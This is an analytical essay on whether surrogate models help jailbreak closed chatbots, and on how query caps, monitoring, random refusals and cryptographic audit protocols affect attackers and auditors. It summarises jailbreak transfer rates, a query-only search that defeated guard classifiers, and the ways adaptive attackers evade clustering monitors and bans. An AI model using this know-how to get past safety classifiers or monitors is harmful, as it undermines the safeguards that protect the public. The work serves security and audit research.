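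Early chatbots were closer to the second case. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), prompts prepared on two open models worked more than 45% of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those rates are a poor guide to current systems. Mu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, already found that transfer worked less well against newer versions. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards.)

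In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found evidence that jailbreaks transfer better from a stand-in model that has learned from the target. They compared 20 open models and found no pair with very similar internal representations of text but weak transfer. In all three further pairs they tested, jailbreaks transferred better after the stand-in was trained on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests.

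This only partly supports the second premise. The targets were open models with up to 27 billion parameters and no guard classifiers, which Angell and colleagues recommend as a defence. The stand-ins also learned nothing about which requests the targets refused. They became more useful because they came to resemble the targets in general, so a company could not have prevented this by hiding its refusals, and the result is not evidence that a learned refusal boundary helps an attacker.

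Some outsiders already have a model that closely resembles the target. *One Leak Away* (2025) finds that when a company builds a private model by further training a public one, weaknesses in the public model can carry over. An attacker who knows which public model the company used may have little reason to train a copy. Consistent with this, Angell and colleagues found that training a stand-in on answers from a model in its own family barely made the two more similar.

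The largest reported gain from a surrogate required access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) took their surrogate directly from the weights of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Attacks prepared on this part of the model succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks prepared on the whole model. Outsiders don't have the weights of closed systems like Claude or ChatGPT, and a surrogate trained on replies is a much rougher copy. Llama 2 also left more room for improvement than the other three models in the study, on which direct attacks already succeeded 62% to 94% of the time.

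### Whether a copy replaces queries

An attack may not need a surrogate. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an automated search beat two leading guard classifiers using only whether each query was blocked. Beating Anthropic's classifier took about 660,000 queries and cost $330, and beating OpenAI's took about 800,000 and cost $210.

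Attacks on these systems are therefore possible without a surrogate. This was less clear a few months earlier, when *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treated transfer as the main worry because no method with only black-box access had produced prompts that worked on leading models across many harmful requests. AISI's search has since produced such prompts. Davies and colleagues knew of no surrogate-based attack that had done the same against either classifier, although that may partly reflect how few people have tried.

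Skill was a larger obstacle to the attack than money. Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less, but the search took months to develop, and according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. Building a surrogate would have added to this work.

A copy could still reduce the number of queries an attack needs. On two datasets of small images, Suya and colleagues found that local models cut the average number of queries by more than 75%. They assumed that the attacker already had these models, so the figure leaves out the work of making them. Retraining the local models on the target's outputs during the attack was not generally useful. Most of the reduction came from having a model of the same task, rather than from learning about the particular target.

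For a copy that does learn from the target, the saving has to include the training queries. Let *Q*₀ be the number of queries an attack takes without a copy, *Q*ₜ the number that train the copy, and *Q*₁ the number the attack still takes afterwards. The total saving is

*Q*₀ − *Q*ₜ − *Q*₁.

If the attacker cares only about queries that look suspicious, each term counts only in proportion to its suspicious share, *s*:

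*s*₀*Q*₀ − *s*ₜ*Q*ₜ − *s*₁*Q*₁.

The second saving can be positive even when the first is negative. For example, Mu and colleagues report that attacks using a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on harmless exchanges succeeded on up to 92% of harmful requests, with about 3.1 detectable queries per request. A common method without a copy succeeded on 84%, with 27.4 detectable queries per request. Over the 50 requests in their test, that is about 155 detectable queries instead of 1,370.

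However, they trained their copies on between 1,000 and 20,000 exchanges. If all the other method's queries were detectable, a copy trained on 1,000 exchanges would start to reduce the total number of queries after about 41 harmful requests, and one trained on 20,000 after about 820. Someone who wanted a single harmful answer would send far more queries with the copy than without it, but fewer suspicious ones.

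The gain in secrecy is also uncertain. A query counted as detectable if a small Meta classifier labelled it a jailbreak, but OpenAI may look for other signs. The difference in success rates is four requests out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

A surrogate that predicts refusals would probably offer less secrecy than a copy trained on harmless exchanges. To learn the boundary, it needs examples from both sides, so its builder has to send requests that the target refuses. ChatGPT refused about 31% of Reuter and Schulze's test questions. At that rate, 10,000 training queries would include about 3,100 refusals. That is more than twice the number of detectable queries that Mu and colleagues' comparison method needed for all 50 requests. Most of those refusals would be for rude questions, which may not worry a company much, but an attacker interested in weapons would need refusals about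 weapons.

An attacker who gets the surrogate from someone else doesn't have to send the suspicious queries needed to train it. So a surrogate that an auditor has trained openly could save an attacker more suspicious queries than one the attacker trains in secret, if its predictions help with the attack.

### What the savings are worth

AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, and Davies and colleagues expect that ordinary accounts with so many blocked requests would probably lose access. Because the attack costs little money, the most likely benefit of a surrogate is that the provider sees fewer queries.

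Even a large reduction in blocked queries may not be enough. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries had been blocked, and a company closed an account after 100 blocked queries. An attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. With a surrogate that cut blocked queries by 75%, the attacker would still use up 825, and getting by with one account would require a cut of 99.97%.

Against a weaker target, a surrogate could determine whether an attack succeeds even if it saves fewer requests. If a company closed accounts after ten suspicious requests, an attacker who needed 27 would usually lose the account before succeeding, while one who needed three usually wouldn't. A surrogate is therefore most useful to an attacker who is already fairly close to succeeding without being caught. Transfer also has its best record in this situation, since the encouraging results come from older or less protected chatbots.

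An attacker with thousands of accounts can do without the saving. Someone with a single account would value it more, but may not have the skill to build a surrogate and prepare attacks on it. Davies and colleagues point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and smaller query budgets. AISI's result doesn't show that the classifiers fail to stop such attackers, and a surrogate would help them mainly if someone else had already built it and prepared the attacks.

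### The comparison nobody has made

Testing the third and fourth premises requires an experiment that compares attacks on a closed target with and without a surrogate learned from outside, using the same total number of queries. Each existing study has some of these features.

| Study | Closed commercial target | Copy learned from the target's replies | Compared with attacks without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
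| Papernot and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suya and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Angell and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Mu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Mu and colleagues have all three, but they did not equalise the total number of queries, and their target was much older than the systems AISI tested.

No study from 2026 appears to have filled the gap. The closest in design, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compares six ways of copying a chatbot, with the same number of queries for each. It measures how capable the copies are and how closely they behave like the original, but not whether attacks developed on the copies also work on the original. The best method differed between the two measures, so the most capable copy may not be the most useful to an attacker.

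A good experiment would compare three groups of testers with the same query limit, counting any queries used for training. The first group would have no local model, the second would have a ready-made public model, and the third would have a surrogate trained on the target's replies. Without the second group, researchers could mistake the benefit of having any local model for that of learning the target's boundary. They should count blocked requests as well as successes, because a surrogate would most likely help attackers by making them harder to detect. AISI or a company could run the experiment on exempt accounts and publish the totals without the prompts.

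If attackers with a surrogate succeeded with far fewer blocked requests than attackers with a public model, there would be good reason to restrict access to surrogates. If the two groups did about equally well, restrictions would do little, because attackers could use public models instead. Current evidence on refusal surrogates slightly favors the second outcome, since the gains in transfer came from general resemblance to the target, but it covers too few targets to settle the question.

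### Whether developers can find the gaps first

Developers can use a surrogate too, and repair the weaknesses it reveals before anyone exploits them. Unlike attackers, they can start before release and test every suggestion on the real system without risking a ban, so they also need a surrogate less than anyone else. A small copy might make their searches faster, but they can use the model's weights, as Noirot Ferrand and colleagues did with Llama 2, to make a better one than any outsider could. A surrogate learned from replies would mainly help independent researchers who want to find gaps and report them.

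Transfer could also support a defence directly. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* examines whether prompts that defeat a large model also defeat small ones. If they do, a company could run each incoming prompt on small models and check their replies for harmful content before the large model answers.

A given number of repairs helps less when there are more gaps. Suppose developers repair 15 gaps out of 20. If an attacker then finds one of the original 20 at random, there is a 25% chance that it is still open. If there were 10,000 gaps, repairing 15 would leave that chance at 99.85%. Developers do better than this if they search with the same surrogate as the attackers, because both are then likely to find many of the same gaps. This is an argument for giving developers any surrogate that attackers might obtain.

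AISI's experience suggests that finding a weakness first doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and developed countermeasures. Yet *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reports that the same kind of attack got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The test used 25 harmful biology prompts and scored the exchanges with the classifier alone, so it doesn't show whether countermeasures that look for patterns across many requests would have caught the attacker. The result fits AISI's view that the weakness is general to such classifiers and that a developer can't remove it by fixing individual prompts.

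Repairs can also make a system refuse too much, as López-Ávila and colleagues found when they trained a model to refuse political manipulation. A developer who used a surrogate to find gaps would therefore need to measure refusals of harmless requests before and after each repair, and an outside auditor could check the result.

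## Query limits and monitoring, and whom they stop

Developers can't find and fix every gap, so companies also try to limit what outsiders can learn by sending requests. They can cap the number of requests, close suspicious accounts, look for patterns across many requests, reveal less in each refusal, or keep changing the boundary. All of these make a surrogate harder to build, but they also make the target harder to audit, and an attacker can often get around them in ways an auditor can't.

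### Caps on requests

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. If the cap were 1,000 a day, the AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifier, which used about 660,000 queries, would take almost two years with one account and about a week with 100. An attacker who needs only 100 attempts wouldn't reach the cap, so it mainly slows attacks on targets that are already well defended.

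The cap also delays a surrogate only briefly. Collecting 10,000 replies, as Reuter and Schulze did, would take ten days, after which the surrogate's owner can run it without limit. Even a much lower cap might not prevent copying. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues benchmarked defences against model extraction, which means training a copy on a service's replies. With the simplest copying method, the copy's average accuracy on six tests of ability was 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. This doesn't prove that 100 queries are enough, because each copy started as a capable chatbot and may have learned little from any number of replies. Learning what a target refuses could also take more examples than learning how it answers.

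Few people send 1,000 requests a day by hand, so the cap barely affects ordinary users. It hinders auditors a lot, since they need many replies and can't easily spread the work over dozens of accounts without breaking the company's rules.

### How an audit comes to look like an attack

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate refusal rates on 50 topics, each to within 2 percentage points. This takes about 1,540 requests per topic, or 77,000 in total. If the target refuses 20% of them, the auditor collects about 15,000 refusals. The table compares this audit with some that need fewer requests. The surrogate in the third row agrees with the target on 95% of requests, takes 10,000 requests to train, and needs 480 more per topic to correct its errors.

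| Audit | Requests | Refusals | Days at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 topics, within 2 points | 77,000 | 15,400 | 77 |
| 50 topics, within 5 points | 12,300 | 2,500 | 12 |
| 50 topics, within 2 points, with a surrogate | 34,000 | 6,800 | 34 |
| One topic, within 5 points | 250 | 50 | Less than 1 |

If the company reviews every account that collects 100 refusals in a month, the auditor in the first row will pass that number on the first day, while the auditor in the last row never will. Counting refusals alone cannot distinguish the large audit from an attacker's search, because both consist of thousands of refused requests on sensitive subjects. The first auditor could stay unnoticed by sending only 250 requests, but that would leave five per topic, far too few to measure anything.

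A surrogate would more than halve the number of requests, so query caps make surrogates more attractive to auditors who need many rates. However, 6,800 refusals would still trigger the monitoring alarm.

The same rule would catch some ordinary users, mostly people whose work is close to the boundary. Weidener and colleagues found a refusal rate of 30.2% on their biology prompts. At that rate, a biologist who sent 20 requests every working day would get about 120 refusals a month.

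Even a more accurate monitor would flag mostly innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10 million users are attackers, and a monitor flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 other people. If the company automatically closed every flagged account, about eleven in twelve of the closed accounts would belong to innocent people.

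### What a ban costs

An attacker who loses one account can often move to another. An auditor who tried this would risk the audit's credibility, and OpenAI says it also closes a banned person's other accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its images plagiarised existing works. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the people involved, so it's unclear how common such suspensions were.

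They also say that researchers may avoid the most sensitive subjects, or share findings only with close contacts, for fear of losing accounts they need for other work. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out people who avoided such research entirely because of the risk, so it may understate the problem.

A security researcher who was taking apart the software of his own Samsung television wrote on 23 October 2026 that OpenAI had closed his account, which held about $500, for "cyber abuse". He said he had never used OpenAI's tools to attack anything. Eleven days later he posted an email in which OpenAI apologised and restored the account, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report based on his posts and screenshots. In the meantime, an OpenAI researcher wrote that most such blocks were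 accidents, because the line was hard to draw, and that the company had never banned reverse engineering. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, also reports that OpenAI called the blocks accidental.

The researcher was not auditing refusals, but an auditor could lose an account in the same way. A project like AI Watchman, which repeats its tests every two weeks, could miss a whole round because of an eleven-day ban, and nobody could collect the missing data later. The researcher's dispute drew wide attention online, and a graduate student with no following might wait longer for an apology.

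### Looking for patterns across requests

An automated attack often sends many variations of one request. Each may look harmless alone, so some monitors group similar requests and judge the group as a whole. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that such monitoring stopped nearly all the existing automated attacks tested, but that attackers who adapted to it succeeded up to 100% of the time.

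Auditors also send many variations of one request. The Oversight Board, for example, put the names of 40 authorities into the same two templates. An auditor who does not adapt could therefore be easier to stop than an attacker who does. If the company blocks every request that resembles a suspicious group of requests, it may also refuse ordinary users' harmless requests on the same subject.

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors that look for copying rather than harmful requests. Each compares a batch of 50 queries with ordinary traffic. Two of them flagged all 20 batches from a copying method that writes its own questions, using templates and follow-ups. When the copier took queries from a collection of mostly real users' prompts, one of these two detectors flagged none of the 20 batches and the other flagged one. The third detector did badly in both tests.

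The successful detectors seem to have recognised artificial questions, whatever their purpose. Liu and colleagues did not test them on audits, but auditors rely heavily on templated questions, while a careful copier can send questions like those of ordinary users. A company using such a detector might therefore catch more auditors than copiers.

Monitoring might also flag many ordinary users. The two successful detectors raised no false alarms, but Liu and colleagues had only four batches of harmless queries left to test them on. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all harmless batches would still have a one in 16 chance of passing that test.

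Companies do act on patterns across accounts. OpenAI's *Security* page, for example, lists a post from September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

### Refusals that reveal less

A company can also make each reply less informative without changing its query limits. The mildest way to do this is to stop giving reasons for refusals. An auditor could still count refusals, but would find it much harder to tell whether a classifier or the model was responsible, which Jordan did with the help of reason codes. An ordinary user wouldn't know whether to reword the request or complain. The attacker would probably lose least, since AISI's search depended only on whether each query was blocked.

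Hiding the refusal altogether would hurt an attacker more. If a company silently gave worse answers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, an attacker building a surrogate would mistake them for ordinary answers and train it on false labels. But an auditor can't count refusals that look like answers, and a user may rely on a bad answer, believing it is the best the system can do.

Another option is to add random refusals. A company can't safely add errors in the other direction, because it would then answer some harmful requests. If it refuses a random share *r* of the requests that it would otherwise answer, the measured refusal rate rises from *p* to

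*p*′ = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

If the true rate were 20% and *r* were 5%, an auditor would measure 24%. If the company disclosed *r*, the auditor could recover the true rate as (*p*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*). Comparisons between groups would stay fairly accurate even without disclosure, because the gap is only multiplied by 1 − *r*, so 20 points would appear as 19.

The attacker could send each request twice. If the random refusals are independent, an otherwise acceptable request has a one in 400 chance of being refused both times. The company could prevent this by always giving the same verdict on the same wording, but then the attacker could reword the request. Ordinary users would lose one in 20 of the answers they should have received, and most would not think to ask again.

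### Defences that alter the answers

Most published defences against extraction protect a model's abilities, not its refusal boundary. Some change the replies so that a copy learns less from them. Liu and colleagues tested three of these against three methods of copying a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 1,000 queries each. One method trains the copy directly on the replies, one writes follow-up questions to get more varied replies, and one trains the copy to prefer the target's replies to its own. The table shows the change in the copy's average accuracy under each defence, in percentage points.

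| Defence | Direct training | Follow-up questions | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only Trace Rewriting reduced the copy's accuracy under all three methods, each time by less than one percentage point. The undefended copies scored between 58% and 63%, so a thief would hardly notice the difference.

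Defences meant to identify a copy afterwards were no more reliable. Radioactivity hides a statistical mark in the replies and later looks for it in a suspected copy. It once reported overwhelming evidence of the mark, with a *p*-value of about 3 in 100 million, in a copy trained on unmarked replies. Another test measures how often a suspected copy's answers to a set of questions agree with the original's. It scored two of three real copies below all four models that had not learned from the original's replies, and the third copy below two of the four. Given one copy and one of those other models, it would have picked out the copy only one time in six. A company that relied on either test could accuse an auditor of copying a model the auditor had never used.

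Liu and colleagues measured the defences' effect on the copies, but not on the answers customers receive. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured both for a smaller Qwen model. Removing the reasoning from replies and leaving only the final answer cut the copy's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4%, but it cut the service's own score even more, from 78.4% to 12.6%. Giving deliberately wrong replies to 30% of prompts was a worse trade-off, lowering the copy's score only to 66.6% while the service's own fell to about 60%. Paraphrasing the replies did not reliably weaken the copy, and it introduced errors into the code the service produced.

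None of the nine settings that Jiang tested gave strong protection with little burden on users. The attacker in the study was also simple, sending each prompt once and training on whatever came back. Copying was probably easier than usual because the copy and the original came from the same family of models.

These defences would do even less to protect a refusal boundary. Someone building a surrogate needs to know only whether the model refused, and neither paraphrasing the output nor withholding the model's reasoning hides that. To conceal the boundary, a company would have to falsify or disguise the model's refusals, which would have the drawbacks for users described above.

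### Boundaries that change

Updating the safeguards often would make surrogates outdated sooner. It could also break an attack that took months to develop, although AISI's kind of attack still worked on a later version of Anthropic's classifier. An attacker who has found a gap can use it within minutes, so the boundary only needs to stay unchanged during the search. Like rate limits, frequent updates therefore work best against attackers who need a long search.

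Auditors need the boundary to stay unchanged for longer than attackers do. With 1,000 requests a day and monthly updates, an auditor could measure about 19 topics to within 2 percentage points on each version. An audit of all 50 would span three versions, so a difference between two topics might only reflect an update made between the measurements. Some requests that worked for ordinary users one month would fail the next, and businesses would have to retest products built on the system after each update.

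### Separating auditors by identity

Auditors and attackers can send the same requests, so a company may do better to consider who is sending them and under what rules. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments along these lines, which they call a legal and a technical safe harbour.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith. In the United States, it might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act about bypassing technical protections. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid harming anyone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good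 faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies in early 2024. The promise does not prevent criminal prosecution, and no company can change that.

Companies already offered similar protection for traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, but usually not for research on what a model says or refuses. OpenAI extended its policy to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A policy written for security flaws would still need adjusting for audits of refusals. For example, a 90-day wait before publication makes sense for a prompt that defeats a safeguard but would make little sense for AI Watchman's finding about abortion, since GPT-5's refusals returned to normal within a week and publishing the refusal rate helped no attacker.

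The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. A company can arrange it in advance by letting universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers, who then use keys that identify their requests. The approving organisation is responsible for any misuse. Or the company can review suspensions afterwards through an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

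Proponents of safe harbours argue that they would not help malicious users, because anyone found on review to have broken the rules would lose the protection. This is convincing for protection from lawsuits, which come after the event. It is less convincing for protection from account suspension, since someone who has already obtained instructions for a weapon keeps them even if a review later closes the account. Advance approval therefore seems necessary for audits that test dangerous requests. Appeals against suspension may be enough for audits of over-refusal, where the requests are harmless.

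Some companies already sort users by identity. In August 2026 OpenAI offered new levels of access for defensive security work to approved users only, including a model that complies more readily with authorised requests to look for vulnerabilities (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). This access would not suit an auditor of refusals, who needs to test the boundary that the public faces, but without the public's rate limits and bans. An auditor given a more permissive model would measure a system that most people never use.

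Professional status alone is a poor guide to who deserves an exemption. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports a September 2026 case in which the people Anthropic suspected of misuse were researchers. Whoever grants access therefore has to consider what applicants plan to test as well as where they work.

### Who gets to choose the critics

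The main objection to vetted access is that it lets companies choose their critics. A company could approve researchers who share its priorities, reject or ignore those who have embarrassed it before, and then cite the programme as proof of openness. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps them get access, and they note that some applicants never hear back. This impression doesn't establish favouritism, and a backlog could explain the silence, but outsiders can't tell which it is unless the company publishes its decisions.

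One response is for a company to let an outside organisation decide which researchers get access. Meta has done this for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. The company still chooses the intermediary, though, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pick only a few intermediaries or leave out the most critical organisations. They suggest that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, help choose them.

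Another reply is to protect anyone who follows the published rules, including a journalist or a researcher whom the company dislikes, instead of approving individuals. An independent reviewer would settle disputes. This is the better answer for audits of over-refusal, but it fails for the most dangerous subjects, for the reason already given, so someone must still decide whom to approve for those. Publishing the number of applications, the criteria and the reasons for each rejection would at least make favouritism easier to detect.

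The law can also override a company's choice about researcher access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator vets researchers who apply and can require a very large online platform or search engine to give them data for research on certain risks to society. But this duty mainly concerns data the company already holds, while an auditor of refusals needs to send new requests. It applies to a chatbot only if the service counts as a very large platform or search engine.

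The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them for testing in good faith. However, signing is voluntary, and the companies set the criteria for selecting evaluators. The commitment concerns severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it probably would not cover an audit of needless refusals about religion or abortion.

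## Audits that a company cannot game

Approved access protects auditors' accounts, but it also lets the company identify their requests. A company that wants a good result could answer those requests differently, or answer them honestly and change the system after the audit. Either way, the published refusal rate would be wrong for ordinary users, even though the auditor calculated it correctly. An audit is manipulation-proof if its result stays valid despite these tactics. Some proposed methods require the auditor to learn so much about the model that the audit itself would produce a surrogate.

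### What Meta did with regulators' searches

A well-documented case of this problem comes from advertising. Meta runs a public database, the Ad Library, where anyone can search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators used it to check how well Meta was dealing with scam ads. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), the company estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

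Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and for four days they found none. Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

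A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Meta did remove them from both, but the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all ads, and Meta had cleaned the sample more thoroughly than the rest. The sample could contain no scams while scams that used other words kept running. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam ads broke the Digital Services Act, as AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports.

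A company could game an audit of refusals. AI Watchman asks for the same Wikipedia pages every two weeks, so a developer who noticed the pattern could make its model stop refusing those requests and change nothing else. The developer wouldn't need to retrain the model, since a list of exceptions placed in front of it would be enough. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but an auditor who counts refusals couldn't tell if one had.

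### How few answers need to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a company would have to falsify. They consider an audit that compares how often a system gives a certain verdict to two groups, and that the company passes if the gap is no larger than some limit ε. Applied to refusals, this is the gap between the refusal rates for requests about two groups. If the true gap on the auditor's requests is *d*, and the smaller group has *n*ₘᵢₙ requests, the company must change at least

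*m* = (*d* − ε) *n*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up. In an audit of 400 requests with 200 about each group, one changed answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point. Two changed answers are therefore enough to hide a disparity of 0.01, or one point, above the limit. If only 40 of the 400 requests concerned the smaller group, one would be enough.

An auditor can try to catch this with check questions, which are requests whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from asking them through an ordinary account. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* check questions has a chance *q* of going unrecognised, the auditor catches at least one false answer with probability

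1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With 20 check questions that the company can't recognise, the chance of catching at least one of two changes in 400 is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 requests, and would then have little need for the company's answers.

Check questions protect fairly well against a company that hides a large gap, because it has to change more answers, but very little against one that is just over the limit. Suppose a target refuses 14% of 100 requests about one group and 34% of 100 about another, and the largest gap allowed is 5 points. The company would have to change 15 of the 200 answers, and 20 check questions that it could not recognise would catch it 79% of the time. If it could recognise half of them, the chance would drop to 53%.

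### Hiding the audit inside a larger one

In the Ad Library case, Meta knew which searches mattered. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides from the company which requests the auditor will check. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate requests. The company records its system's answer to every one and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole table, so the company cannot alter the table later. The auditor then picks a random subset of requests and retrieves only those answers, and the company does not learn which ones.

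The last step uses private information retrieval. To get one answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the wanted position and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies the still-encrypted list by its table and returns a result that only the auditor can read. Each retrieval took about a thousandth of a second for a 128-kilobyte table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no verdicts. The auditor learns no more about the company's refusal boundary than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

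Godinot and colleagues used their formulas to compare the protocol with an ordinary audit on several data sets. In each case, they assumed the company wanted to hide half of its true gap. The table shows three of their results.

| Data set and groups | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, hidden audit | Detection with 50 check questions, ordinary | Detection with 50 check questions, hidden |
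|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The company has to change about four times as many answers. The chance of catching it rises substantially but remains tiny for the hate-speech data, where the gap was under one percentage point and one group made up only 8% of the examples.

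The fourfold increase has two causes. First, the candidate set was twice as large as the audit set, which doubled the number of changes but not the share of answers changed, and detection depends on the share. The second doubling comes from assuming a cautious company. Because the company can't know which answers the auditor will draw, Godinot and colleagues had it erase the whole gap, instead of half, to guard against an unlucky sample. A company willing to risk failing about half the time could aim exactly at the limit, and would then be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit.

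The protocol still rules out the easiest way to cheat, which is to fix only the requests that the auditor will check. It doesn't stop a company from falsifying answers throughout the candidate set, because the company knows what is in it. It also doesn't test requests outside the set, so a company could pass while treating unlisted subjects quite differently.

### A guarantee against later changes

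Even perfectly honest answers describe only the model that gave them. Yan and Zhang therefore ask what an audit can guarantee if the company replaces the model afterwards. They assume that the new model must repeat every answer the auditor recorded, since the auditor could ask those questions again, but can differ anywhere else. Let μ(*h*) be the audited value for model *h*, such as its gap between two groups, and let μ̂ be the auditor's estimate. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if

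|μ(*h*) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model *h* that the company might use and that agrees with all the recorded answers. This definition covers changes after the audit. It assumes that the answers during the audit were genuine.

A random sample can fail this test badly even when it gives an accurate estimate. Suppose there are 2,000 possible requests about a religion, and an auditor sends a random 1,000 of them and finds that the target refuses 200. The estimate of 20% is probably very close to the truth. But without changing any of the recorded answers, the company could later raise the true rate to 60% by refusing all of the other 1,000 requests, or lower it to 10% by answering all of them.

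The auditor can do better only if the model follows a rule of a known kind, so that its answers to some requests determine its answers to others. Suppose the company's system gives each of 1,000 requests a public risk score and refuses everything above a secret threshold. The auditor can locate the threshold with about ten requests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Any later system of the same kind that repeats those ten answers must give the same verdict on all 1,000 requests.

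In that example, the auditor gets the guarantee by learning the entire boundary, which isn't always necessary. Yan and Zhang describe a method that chooses each query to narrow the range of possible gaps and stops when the range is small enough, even if many different models still fit the answers. But finding the best query is computationally intractable in general. A more direct method is to learn the model so closely that any remaining candidate must have nearly the same gap, which amounts to reconstructing it. An auditor who wants this kind of guarantee is therefore pushed towards building the copy that companies fear attackers will build.

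### Why flexible models defeat the guarantee

Reconstruction doesn't help the auditor when the model is very flexible. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered models that can reproduce any pattern of verdicts. The answer to one request then doesn't constrain the answer to any other. They proved that no strategy for choosing requests gives a better guarantee than random sampling with the same number of requests from each group. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the company uses.

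For such models, the width of the range in which the gap could lie after the audit is

2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of each group's possible requests that the auditor sent. A gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so the width is 2 before the audit. Sending a tenth of all possible requests about each group only reduces it to 1.8. Random sampling is the best strategy here in the sense that every strategy is almost useless. This doesn't contradict the savings that Hartmann and colleagues achieved by choosing queries carefully, because they were measuring a system as it was, with no guarantee about later versions.

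In experiments on three data sets, a company using simple linear models could change its gap only a little when the data set was large, but with some models based on decision trees it could change the gap almost without limit. The 2024 study concludes that regulators should have more than black-box access.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm a company with a fully flexible model could do after an audit of limited size. Let *N* be the number of requests whose verdicts would widen the gap if the company reversed them, *B* the number that the auditor can check, and *s*ₘₐₓ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses, the company can widen the gap by at least

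(*N* − *B*)/*s*ₘₐₓ,

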